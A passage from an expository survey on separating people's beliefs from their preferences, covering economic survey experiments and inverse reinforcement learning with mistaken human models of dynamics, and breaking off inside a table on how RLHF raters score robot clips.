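| €10.00 | 55% | 34% |

Proposers overestimated how often responders would accept low offers and greatly underestimated how often they would accept nearly even ones. They correctly expected some responders to reject very generous offers, as 43% did.

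The answers were also noisy and depended on how the question was worded. Proposers gave lower chances of acceptance when asked about acceptance than when asked about refusal. By the model's estimates, the difference was about 26 percentage points for an offer of €7 and 6 points for €4.50. Bellemare and colleagues assumed that the true belief lay midway between the answers to the two versions, which is reasonable but hard to check. Even after this correction, the random error in a single answer had a standard deviation of about 25 points.

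Their model of preferences starts from the money a player receives. It subtracts a penalty for having less than the other player and another for having more, and lets both penalties curve as the gap grows. As in Manski's example, proposers multiply the resulting utility by the chance of acceptance. In the *Supplement to "Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population"* (2008), Bellemare and colleagues write out each proposer's contribution to the likelihood, which in outline is

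$$L_i=\int C_i(u)\,B_i(u)\,f(u)\,du$$

$C_i$ is the probability of the offer the proposer made, and $B_i$ is the probability of the eight beliefs they stated. $u$ stands for three traits the researchers cannot observe: dislike of having less, dislike of having more, and optimism about acceptance. The integral averages over the possible values of these traits, weighted by their distribution $f$.

The distribution $f$ allows the traits to be correlated, which matters for the estimates. If optimistic proposers also tend to be greedier, a researcher who compares them with pessimists would mistake low offers caused by greed for an effect of optimism. Psychologists had already found that the probabilities people state are related to how much they value the outcomes. Bellemare and colleagues also report that the more optimistic proposers in their data were less bothered by ending up with the smaller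 share.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the model on held-back data from a second group, who played the dictator game. In this game the other player has to accept whatever the proposer gives, so the proposer's choice depends only on preferences. If the model had mixed up beliefs and preferences in the ultimatum game, its predictions for the dictator game should be wrong. The researchers made one set of predictions using the model with stated beliefs and another using a model in which they assumed every proposer knew the true acceptance rates.

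| Amount given | Actual dictators | Predicted with stated beliefs | Predicted with rational expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 7.3% | 6.9% | 67.1% |
| €1.50 | 1.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| €3.00 | 10.8% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| €4.50 | 51.1% | 44.2% | 2.0% |
| €5.50 | 25.0% | 31.1% | 28.5% |
| €7.00 or more | 4.2% | 3.2% | 2.2% |

The rational-expectations model predicted that two thirds of people would keep everything, but only about one in fourteen did. In the ultimatum game itself, it fitted the overall pattern of offers about as well as the model with stated beliefs. The two models differed most clearly for the 66 proposers under 35. The rational-expectations model predicted that 12.3% of them would offer €1.50, and the model with stated beliefs predicted 1.8%. The actual share was 1.5%.

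The failure probably occurs because, at true acceptance rates, fear of refusal can explain why low offers are rare without any concern for fairness. At those rates, a purely selfish proposer earns about €5.12 on average by offering €4.50 and only €2.24 by offering €3. At the rates proposers seem to have believed in, the two offers earn almost the same, €2.99 and €2.93, so something else must explain why many people offered about half. In the model, that explanation is a dislike of unequal shares.

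This is strong evidence that stated beliefs helped, although the comparison slightly favors them. The rational-expectations model gave everyone the same belief, so it may have done badly partly because it ignored differences between people. Proposers also stated their beliefs after making their offers, which kept the questions from influencing the offers but let people justify what they had just done. Someone who offered €4.50 out of kindness might say that a lower offer would have been rejected. The model using stated beliefs assumes that reporting errors are unrelated to the offer, so it would treat this excuse as a real belief.

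The estimates also suggest that similar behaviour had different causes in different groups. In simulations of men without jobs, young, well-educated men and old, less-educated men both mostly made nearly even offers. The younger men did so largely because they expected low offers to be rejected, and the older men largely because they disliked unequal shares.

### Contraception and a test from outside the model

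Delavande (2008), in *Pill, Patch, or Shot?*, asked women how likely they thought outcomes such as pregnancy and sexually transmitted disease were under each contraceptive method. She combined their answers with the methods they used to estimate how much weight they gave each outcome. Effectiveness, protection against disease and a partner's disapproval mattered most. An earlier version, *Pill, Patch or Shot?*, reports that the women's beliefs were about right on average but varied a lot between women, which population averages would have hidden. The sample had only 100 women, 97 of whom already used modern contraception.

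In *Subjective Expectations and Demand for Contraception*, Miller, de Paula and Valente (2025) used a similar method in southern Mozambique. They analysed interviews with 584 women who were married or living with a partner and did not want a child in the next two years, 30% of whom used no contraception. The women expressed probabilities by choosing up to 20 dried beans, after practising on everyday events such as going to the market. Most seemed to understand the task, as fewer than 8% at first mistakenly gave themselves a higher chance of pregnancy within one year than within five.

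On average, the women put their risk of pregnancy within a year without contraception at 78%, compared with the World Health Organization's figure of 85%. They were nearly right about condoms but thought hormonal methods were much less reliable than they are. They put the risk with implants at 25%, when the true figure is below 1%.

Correcting this large error would raise contraceptive use by only 0.1 percentage points, according to the model, because the women did not appear to choose among methods by how well they prevent pregnancy. They did respond to the risk of pregnancy without contraception. If the women who underestimated that risk believed it was 85%, use in this group would rise by 6.7 points. Across the whole sample, use would rise by 7.5 points if all women were certain that their partners approved of every method, but by just 1.1 points if every cost and supply problem were removed.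 The result for effectiveness differs from Delavande's. The two groups of women may have wanted different things, but noise in the answers may also have made effectiveness look less important than it was, since random error in a measured belief usually weakens its apparent effect on choice.

The finding about partners is open to the objection that women justify choices they have already made by coming to believe that their partner approves. For every method, users thought their partner more likely to approve of it than users of other methods did. Women on injections, for example, put the chance of approval for injections at 70%, compared with 49% among women who used nothing. But partners may really have influenced the choice.

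Miller and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this is a serious problem. Women did not rate their own method as better at preventing pregnancy, which is reassuring about pregnancy risk but is little evidence about approval. Those who had used a method for longer also did not generally describe it more favourably, but this comparison would miss anyone who adopted a justification as soon as she made the choice.

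The number of beans doesn't show how sure a woman is of her answer. Ten beans may mean that she has good reason to think the chance is one half, or that she has no idea. Miller and colleagues assume that how sure she is doesn't affect her choice. If she avoids methods she knows little about, her caution may appear in the model as a dislike of some feature of those methods. Other researchers have asked people for a range of probabilities, in one case about their risk of dementia. Asking for a range takes more interview time, and the researcher still needs a theory of how people choose when their probabilities are vague.

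Miller and colleagues checked the model against independent evidence by changing what some of the women believed. Near the end of the interview, they told a random subsample that about 17 in 20 sexually active women who use no contraception become pregnant within a year. They then asked these women again about their own risk and whether they intended to use contraception in future.

Among the 113 women who had estimated their risk at below 85%, the average belief rose by 23.5 percentage points. The share who intended to use contraception rose by 4.4 points, close to the 4.8-point rise in use that the model predicted for a change in belief of that size. The match is encouraging, but it compares intentions with predicted use, and 4.4 points is a net change of about five women. Among women who were using no contraception, the share who intended to use it rose by 8.2 points, but the model predicted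 a rise in use of only 1.6 points.

The women who had started at 85% or above lowered their estimates after hearing the message, yet their intention to use contraception also rose, by 2.9 points. Miller and colleagues suggest that the message may have made these women surer that the risk was high, or that they may have wanted to please the interviewer. A statistical test found no clear sign that women were trying to please the interviewer, but it was less conclusive for this group. If the message had either effect on the women who had underestimated the risk, the change in their beliefs accounts for less than the full 4.4 points.

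### Changing beliefs within one person

Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, used new information to estimate their model, whereas Miller and colleagues used it to check a model they had already estimated. Wiswall and Zafar asked undergraduates at New York University what they would expect to earn after majoring in each of several fields, how able they thought they were in each, and how likely they were to graduate in it. They then told the students facts about graduates of each field, including their actual earnings, and asked again.

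Comparing different students can be misleading here for the same reason that comparing optimistic and pessimistic proposers can. In an invented example, Ana expects engineering to pay \$100,000 and gives herself a 60% chance of majoring in it, while Ben expects \$60,000 and says 20%. Comparing them would attribute the whole 40-point gap to the \$40,000 difference in expected pay, although Ana may simply like engineering more, and may expect higher pay because she likes it. If both then learn that the figure is \$80,000, and Ana drops to 58% while Ben rises to 22%, the changes suggest that a \$20,000 difference in expected pay shifts the probability by only about 2 points, a tenth of what the first comparison implied.

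A simplified version of the model shows why the second calculation is better. If $p_k$ is a student's stated chance of choosing major $k$, and $p_0$ is the chance of choosing some comparison major, the logit rule gives

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_0} = (\gamma_k-\gamma_0)+\theta\,(w_k-w_0)$$

where $\gamma$ is the student's taste for a major, $w$ is what they expect to earn from it, and $\theta$ is how much earnings matter. Tastes are unlikely to change during the survey. Subtracting the first answer from the second therefore removes them:

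$$\Delta\log\frac{p_k}{p_0} = \theta\,\Delta(w_k-w_0)$$

An and colleagues used a similar subtraction in their study of women's work, but they had to assume that beliefs stayed fixed from year to year. Wiswall and Zafar change students' beliefs between rounds, so they only have to assume that tastes stay fixed. Their subtraction also helps with the problem of justification, where a student already set on finance may exaggerate what it pays. If the exaggeration is the same in both rounds, it cancels out.

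Wiswall and Zafar found that comparisons between students greatly exaggerated the importance of earnings, because students tended to expect higher pay in the fields they liked. In their full model, a 10% rise in expected earnings in a field increased the chance of choosing it by only 0.3% to 0.7%. Tastes mattered most, especially for students further into their degrees, who would find it harder to switch.

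The experiment measured changes in students' stated chances of graduating in each field, not what they went on to study. The information about pay could also have changed other beliefs. For instance, a student who learns that a field pays well may infer that it is competitive. Asking again about ability and other features of each major lets researchers account for such changes, but only in the beliefs the survey covers.

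### Noise, and beliefs that move together

A drawback of measuring changes is that a change between two answers contains the random error of both. Choukhmane and Earnest (2026), in *Correlated Beliefs and Lifecycle Behavior*, measured how large this error can be. They surveyed about 1,000 American adults in July 2025 and 1,000 in January 2026, 600 of whom had also taken part in the first round. In each survey, they asked about expected stock returns near the start and again at the end. Nobody had learned anything about the stock market between the two questions, so any difference between the answers was probably noise.

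If each answer is the true belief plus an independent error, the variance of the difference between the two answers is twice the variance of the error. This gave error variances of 22.5 and 21.2 in the two rounds. The difference between the same people's answers six months apart had a variance of 69.3, so noise accounted for $(22.5+21.2)/69.3$, or 63%, of that variance. The correlation between the rounds was 0.34 in the raw answers and 0.58 after a correction for noise, so people's beliefs were a good deal more stable than their answers. In an experiment like Wiswall and Zafar's, the new information has to change beliefs enough for researchers to distinguish the change from this kind of error. Asking the important questions twice at least lets them estimate the size of the error.

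Choukhmane and Earnest mainly studied how beliefs on different topics go together. They asked about ten topics, including house prices, inflation, wages, job loss and life expectancy. Three common factors explained 53% of the variation in the answers. People who expected high stock returns also tended to expect house prices to rise quickly, with a correlation of 0.43 for national prices. People's views on stocks were almost unrelated to how secure they thought their own jobs were. People with more optimistic views on these topics scored higher on a psychological test of general optimism.

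These patterns are a problem for any study that measures only one belief. Someone who expects high returns from both stocks and bonds has little reason to move money from one to the other. A researcher who asks only about bonds will see someone who expects high returns from them but doesn't buy them, and may conclude that the person cares little about returns.

To see how large the error could be, Choukhmane and Earnest simulated households that save, invest and buy homes over a lifetime. When households differed only in their beliefs about bond returns, a one-point rise in the expected return on bonds lowered the share invested in stocks by 4.45 percentage points. When all beliefs varied together as they did in the survey, the same rise went with a fall of only 0.58 points. The effect of expected stock returns on that share shrank from 3.09 to 2.45 points. The households had the same preferences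 in both simulations, so the smaller effects came entirely from the other beliefs.

These results come from a model of how people should invest given their beliefs, and real investors may respond differently. The direction of the bias also varies. The apparent effect of job-finding beliefs on unemployed people's spending grew by almost half when the other beliefs varied too. A researcher therefore can't correct for unmeasured beliefs by scaling every estimate up. They have to ask about the other beliefs that could affect the choice. Bellemare and colleagues had an easier task because a proposer in the ultimatum game has only one thing to be uncertain about.

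## Demonstrations: inferring goals from people who misjudge how the world works

Researchers can watch people carry out a task instead of asking about their beliefs or having them pick between options. Inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL), a problem Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from a record of what someone did in each situation and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest real-world application, in which Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

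A reward function can be more useful than a copy of someone's behaviour because it may carry over to new circumstances. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A robot that had learned to imitate earlier movements failed completely, but one that had learned a reward function developed a new way of crawling. For this to work with human demonstrations, the reward function must capture what the person wanted but not what they believed about the world.

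Standard methods can't easily avoid assuming something about beliefs. To explain an action, they need the dynamics, the rule that determines which state follows from each state and action. They use the real dynamics and assume that the person knows them, which is again the economists' assumption of rational expectations. When the person's internal dynamics, the ones they believe in, are different, the method has to attribute the resulting mistakes to the person's goals.

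### How maximum-entropy inverse RL works

A widely used version is maximum-entropy inverse RL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008 onwards. It assumes that people choose their actions by the logit rule. Three equations describe such a person:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

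The first equation gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, which rises with the action's score $Q$. The second, the soft Bellman equation, sets $Q$ equal to the reward for the step plus the average value of the states that might follow, where $T$ is the dynamics and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The third gives the value of a state, which is a smoothed version of the score of the best action available there.

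Researchers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as distance travelled or time spent on motorways, and then search for the weights:

1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Work backwards from the future to the present with the soft Bellman equation, to find how someone with that reward would act.
3. Work forwards to predict how often that person would meet each feature.
4. Raise the weights of features that are more common in the demonstrations than in the prediction, lower the others, and repeat until the two match.

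Many kinds of behaviour would match the features equally well. The method picks the most random of them, which is why it is called "maximum entropy". Rawat and Rust show that the result is nearly the same as the dynamic discrete choice model that economists use to study decisions such as whether to work, but economists attribute the randomness to influences on the person that the researcher can't see.

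Both the backward and the forward step use the dynamics. Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in held-out data. Using the real dynamics was reasonable there because taxi drivers know where the streets go, but it is less reasonable for someone learning to fly a drone.

### A grid with two swapped buttons

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A person stands in the centre of a 3×3 grid and makes one move by pressing a button marked left, right, up or down. Reaching the cell on the left is worth 2 to them, and the other cells are worth nothing. The person doesn't know that the left and right buttons are wired the wrong way round.

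By the logit rule, the person presses "left" with probability $e^2/(e^2+3)$, or 71%, and each of the other buttons about 10% of the time, so they end up in the right-hand cell on 71% of their attempts. An observer who knows about the wiring and assumes the person does too starts with a reward of zero everywhere and predicts that the person will reach each cell 25% of the time. To match the demonstrations, the observer has to raise the reward of the right-hand cell until it is 2 higher than the others. More demonstrations only make the observer more confident in this answer.

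A robot that knew the wiring and pursued this reward would go to the right-hand cell every time. If the observer instead used the person's internal dynamics, it would correctly place the reward on the left-hand cell. The robot would then get there by pressing "right", which the person hardly ever did. So a correct inference can lead to better behaviour than any of the demonstrations.

Most false beliefs would be harder to notice. Suppose a walker values getting home at 10, but the extra effort of taking the road reduces that value to 8. A bridge offers a shortcut, but the walker believes it has a 50% chance of being closed, in which case they won't get home at all. They therefore value the bridge at 5 and take the road 95% of the time. In fact the bridge is always open. An observer who assumes the walker knows this will conclude that they dislike crossing bridges, and that this dislike lowers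 the bridge's value from 10 to 5. Disliking bridges is ordinary, so the observer would see nothing in the inferred reward to suggest a mistake. A robot that served the walker using this reward would keep avoiding bridges even if the walker learned that this one is open.

### How large the error can be

The swapped buttons are an extreme case, but even a small error in the dynamics can matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied inverse RL that assumes the wrong model of how people turn rewards into behaviour. They asked when the inferred reward is still guaranteed to have the same best policies as the true one, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions in every state. They proved that, for all the standard models, any difference between the assumed dynamics and the ones behind the behaviour removes this guarantee. They presumed that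 nearly correct dynamics would give nearly correct rewards, but left this for later work.

Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that reducing the error in the assumed dynamics does not improve the worst case. Skalse and Abate compare reward functions using a distance called STARC, which depends on how the functions rank policies. It is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 for most unrelated pairs. They prove that if the assumed dynamics are wrong at all, no method of the usual kind can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

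The proof uses the fact that people who maximise expected reward respond only to averages. Suppose an action leads to one of two states, and the person thinks each is equally likely. A reward of 100 for reaching the first and −100 for reaching the second averages to zero, so the person acts just as they would if neither state mattered. If the true chance of the first state is 51%, the same rewards average to 2. With rewards of a million and minus a million, the true average would be 20,000. An observer can't distinguish any of these rewards from zero by watching the person's behaviour, but they imply very different choices in the real world.

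Skalse and Abate also give an example on a grid. A person believes the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right takes them straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Steps in other directions slip in the same way. In reality the floor isn't slippery at all. The following two sets of rewards, with numbers chosen to fit the example, would produce the same behaviour in this person:

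| Movement | Reward in set 1 | Reward in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, both sets give a step to the right an average reward of 1, a step to the left −1, and a step up or down 0. On the real floor, going right is better under set 1 and going left is better under set 2. So even an observer who knew exactly what the person believed couldn't tell which way a robot should go.

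These are worst cases, and they depend on rewards that vary with how the person moves. If the researcher knows that the person cares only about which cell they reach, the damage from a small error can be small. In the grid with four buttons, suppose the left and right buttons send the person the wrong way 12% of the time, but the person thinks they do so 10% of the time. An observer who assumes the person knows the true figure infers a reward of about 2.05 for the left-hand cell instead of 2, and −0.05 for the right-hand cell instead of 0. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their negative results, but only if the true reward is among those that remain. The restriction also doesn't protect against large errors, since the observer who put the reward in the right-hand cell was already assuming that only the destination mattered.

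Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also constructed small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they identified conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that these conditions include a single best-fitting reward, which is rare in practice, and strong log-concavity, a mathematical property that may not hold in typical problems. They also object to measuring error by the numerical gap between rewards, since two very small rewards can be numerically close and still make opposite actions optimal.

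A wrong guess about how erratic people are does much less harm than a wrong guess about what they believe. Skalse and Abate show that, in the two standard models that treat behaviour as partly random, a wrong guess about the amount of randomness only rescales the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding more noise to the model of a person therefore does not correct for a wrong account of their beliefs.

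### Estimating rewards and dynamics together

An obvious remedy is to treat the person's beliefs as another unknown and estimate them along with the reward. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set the problem up this way. They listed three things to learn from the demonstrations, namely the person's reward function, the dynamics the person believes in, and the real dynamics. Leaving out the starting state, the quantity to maximise is

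$$\sum_t \Big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\log P_{\theta}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The first term measures how well the estimates explain the person's actions and depends on the reward and the believed dynamics. The second measures how well the estimates explain what happened next and depends only on the real dynamics. The algorithm begins with a rough estimate of the dynamics from the observed transitions. It then solves the soft Bellman equation, calculates how the fit would change if each parameter changed slightly, adjusts all the parameters together, and repeats.

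Herman and colleagues mainly wanted to make better use of scarce data. Experts rarely visit bad states, so their demonstrations contain few direct observations of what happens there. But if an expert avoids a shortcut towards the goal, that suggests the shortcut doesn't work. Herman and colleagues estimated both rewards and dynamics more accurately from limited data in tests on an artificial problem and on transfer to a new task.

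This use of the expert's choices relies on the expert being right about the dynamics. The equations allow the expert's beliefs to differ from the real dynamics, but the algorithm and experiments constrained the two to be equal, as Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) point out in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. If the expert avoided the shortcut because of a false rumour, the constrained method would have to attribute that choice to the real dynamics or to the reward.

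Removing the constraint brings back the ambiguity between beliefs and values. On the grid with swapped buttons, someone who knows about the swap and wants the right-hand cell presses "left" 71% of the time, and so does someone who doesn't know about it and wants the left-hand cell. Both explanations fit the actions equally well, and the second term doesn't help distinguish them because it depends only on the real dynamics. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about inferring values and rationality together shows a more general version of this difficulty.

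### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

Reddy and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by working in two stages. They first watched a person attempt tasks whose rewards the researchers knew, and used the mistakes to infer the person's internal dynamics. They then held those dynamics fixed and inferred the person's goals in new tasks. This method varies the goal and keeps beliefs constant, whereas Wiswall and Zafar changed what students believed while their tastes stayed the same.

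Researchers normally learn dynamics by recording which state followed each action. That wouldn't work here, because the person may have expected a different state from the one that followed. The expected states have to come from the actions themselves. With $i$ numbering the training tasks, Reddy and colleagues solve

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n,\;\phi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}-\log\pi_{\theta_i}(a\mid s)$$

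subject to

$$Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T_\phi(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_{\theta_i}(s')\big]\quad\text{for every } i, s \text{ and } a$$

The first line maximizes the probability of the person's actions in the demonstrations $D_i$ under the scores $Q_{\theta_i}$. The second line, the soft Bellman equation, requires each task's scores to follow from that task's known reward $R_i$ and the believed dynamics $T_\phi$. Without it, any scores that fitted the actions would do. The scores differ between tasks, but all the tasks share one $T_\phi$. In practice, the algorithm replaces the exact constraint with a penalty that grows with the square of any violation.

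One training task isn't enough, because many beliefs would explain the same actions. If the only known goal is the left-hand cell, a person who mostly presses "left" shows that they expect this button to take them there and don't expect the others to. Their choices don't show whether they think "up" leads up or down, since neither cell is worth anything to them. Tasks with goals in the other cells can reveal those beliefs. Reddy and colleagues warn of a more extreme failure, in which the algorithm fits the demonstrations by inferring that the person expects every action to lead to the best possible next state.

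They also tried limiting the algorithm to beliefs in which a person might confuse one action with another but expects only states that some action can really reach. This would suit the swapped buttons, where the person who presses "left" expects the real effect of "right". Like Chen and colleagues' method, the limited algorithm can't represent a belief in something impossible.

### What the simulations recovered

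Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated people with known false beliefs. In one set of simulations, the person moved around a 7×7 grid where any of the 49 cells could be the goal. The person mixed up the four direction controls, either in the same way everywhere or differently in different parts of the grid. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, the algorithm recovered the internal dynamics well, and it became more accurate with more training tasks. The limit on beliefs helped when the confusion was the same everywhere but had mixed effects when it varied.

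Reddy and colleagues also simulated a person steering an object towards a target. They took the idea from a 1981 study in which people's intuitions about moving objects tended to neglect inertia. The controls changed the object's speed gradually and it kept drifting afterwards, but the person thought that each key press moved it directly and that it had no inertia. As a result, the person overshot, circled back or left the area. The algorithm correctly learned from these failed attempts that the person believed inertia didn't exist.

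The test most relevant to preferences used the grid again, with the controls mixed up in the same way everywhere. Reddy and colleagues inferred a reward function from the demonstrations, found the best policy for it, and measured how much of the true reward that policy earned. Ordinary maximum-entropy inverse RL, which assumed the person knew the real dynamics, failed to learn the reward. The same method recovered accurate rewards when it used the internal dynamics from the first stage. A version of Herman and colleagues' algorithm that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

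This is good evidence that the two-stage method works when its assumptions hold. The simulated people acted almost perfectly given their beliefs, never revised those beliefs however often they failed, and held the same beliefs in the training tasks as in the new ones. A real person who pressed "left" and kept moving right would probably correct the mistaken belief within a few tries.

### The Lunar Lander study

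Reddy and colleagues then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with the ordinary controls and 45 with assistance, in an order that varied between players. There were nine possible landing sites, giving nine training tasks. The researchers knew the goal in every case because they had told the players where to land.

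Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, controlled the game's physics. The researchers looked for the settings under which the players' unassisted actions made the most sense, and found that game speed mattered far more than the rest. People crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and their actions fitted a slower game better than the real one.

The assistance used this estimate to work out what a player was trying to do. If $a^h$ is the action the player chose, the computer carried out the action

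$$a^*=\arg\min_a D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_\phi(\cdot\mid s,a^h)\,\big\|\,T^{\mathrm{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. In words, the computer predicted where the player expected the craft to go next, and then took whichever real action came closest to sending it there. On the grid with swapped buttons, an assistant of this kind would press "right" whenever the person pressed "left". It wouldn't need to know which cell the person wanted.

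With assistance, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions also rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The study measured how much the method helped people with control, not whether it could recover a real person's reward. Reddy and colleagues supplied the goal when they fitted the beliefs, and the assistance didn't infer one. Only the simulations tested reward inference.

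The fitted dynamics also may not represent what the players believed. Nobody asked them how fast they thought the game was, and someone who understood the physics perfectly but had slow reflexes might also play as though the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The distinction hardly matters for a piloting aid, but it matters a great deal for predicting what a player would do after learning the facts, since a player whose only problem was slow reflexes would have nothing to learn.

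The improvement could also have come partly from slower flight. Assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which may make landing easier whatever the player believes. The study compared assistance only with no assistance, so it can't separate this effect from the benefit of correcting a false belief. A comparison with an assistant that only slowed the craft would have helped.

### When the kind of mistake is unknown

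Reddy and colleagues assumed that people plan well but have false beliefs about the dynamics. Other researchers have modelled different failings, including Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cite that paper for its treatment of people who discount the future hyperbolically. Such people give special weight to immediate rewards and may abandon their own plans when temptation is near.

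Misjudging how people are irrational can harm inference about their goals more than the irrationality itself does. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations with several kinds of irrational behaviour. Inference was much less accurate when it wrongly treated people as roughly rational. This loss was far larger than the differences in accuracy between kinds of irrationality when the method used the correct model of each. In one example, a short-sighted person on a grid headed for a nearby reward because they couldn't see a more distant one. A method that assumed they could see both inferred that the distant reward was worth little to them.

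Learning the pattern of mistakes from data avoids having to choose one in advance. Shah and colleagues, who also used tasks with known goals, trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans and then used it to infer rewards. Overall, this worked better than assuming a standard model of behaviour. But in some cases without random errors, assuming that the person was perfectly rational worked better still, because a person who takes a poor route often still ends up in the right place, and the place where they stop reveals the goal. That assumption is unsafe when people misunderstand the dynamics, because they may stop in the wrong place, as the person with the swapped buttons usually does.

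A more recent method, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), trains a model on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them, so that it can predict the reward behind new behaviour without an explicit account of how people plan. In principle this could handle false beliefs and every other kind of mistake, but only if the examples include people who make the same mistakes. To collect those examples, researchers still have to find situations in which they know what people want.

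Competitive sport provides such situations without an experiment. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues of how professional tennis players choose where to aim each serve. The researchers could safely assume that a server wants to win the game, so they treated the reward as known and estimated how the players thought each direction affected their chances. They still had to restrict the form those beliefs could take. Because the study assumed what players want in order to learn what they believe, it completes only the first of the two stages in Reddy and colleagues' method.

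### Beliefs in the newest methods

Much recent work on inverse RL still leaves out false beliefs about dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a person's demonstrations of a task under several dynamics, which can distinguish rewards that look identical in a single setting. It allows for people who are slightly mistaken about the objective or more erratic than the method assumes, but it requires that one reward close to the true one explain their behaviour under all the dynamics.

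Someone with false beliefs may not meet this requirement. If a researcher watched the person on the grid with the swapped buttons and then again after fixing the wiring, the person would press the same buttons both times but end up on opposite sides. No single reward would explain both results, assuming the person knew how the buttons worked. A researcher who noticed this could at least suspect a false belief. Observations from either setting alone would have looked consistent.

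Other new methods use the real dynamics without specifying them. Rawat and Rust call these methods model-free because they learn directly from records of what people did and what happened next. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of how readers of serialised fiction decide after each chapter whether to continue. The decision depends on what readers expect from the next chapter, but those expectations would be very hard to specify. The method instead uses the chapters that actually followed. This assumes that readers' expectations were right on average. If readers regularly pay for a chapter because they expect it to resolve a cliffhanger, but it regularly doesn't, the method may attribute their purchases to enjoyment of suspense.

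## Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour: what the rater is judging

A demonstration records what a person did, but not what they thought of the result. If the person on the grid with the swapped buttons was dismayed to end up on the right, the record would not show it. Raters who compare clips, short recordings of an AI system's behaviour, see the results as well as the actions. Marklund and Van Roy argue that this may make it easier to separate goals from beliefs than with demonstrations. Whether it is easier depends on what raters are judging when they pick a clip.

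### Three ways to score a clip

A clip is a sequence of states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, that often ends before the task is finished. Researchers generally assume that a rater scores each clip and then chooses by the logit rule, but they disagree about what the score depends on.

The simplest candidate is the partial return, the sum of the rewards in the clip:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

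The OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who trained simulated robots from video clips made this formula popular, and most later work on RLHF has kept it. It implies that raters ignore what happens after the clip ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example of why that is implausible. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but few people would pick it.

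Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge the quality of the decisions. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward anyone could expect to collect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the most they could expect after first taking action $a$. The score is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)\big]$$

Each term is zero for the best available action and negative for any other. The sum of the terms is called the cumulative advantage, and its negative is called regret. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

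Marklund and Van Roy favour a third formula, the bootstrapped return:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

Here $V(s_T)$ is the reward the rater expects after the last state, whether or not that expectation is accurate. The rater's beliefs affect the score only through this term.

### The treasure grid under each formula

In Marklund and Van Roy's example of a robot looking for treasure, one rater wrongly thinks that the grid wraps around. Invented numbers can show how the three formulas treat this mistake. Suppose the grid is a single row of seven cells, with the robot in cell 2 and the treasure in cell 7. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and reaching the treasure adds 10 and ends the task. In clip A the robot takes one step left, to cell 1, and in clip B it takes two steps right, to cell 4.

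The mistaken rater thinks the robot can step left from cell 1 straight into the treasure, and so values that cell at 10 − 1 = 9. An informed rater knows the treasure is six steps away and values the cell at 4. Both raters give cell 4 a value of 7.

| Formula and rater | Clip A | Clip B | Lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
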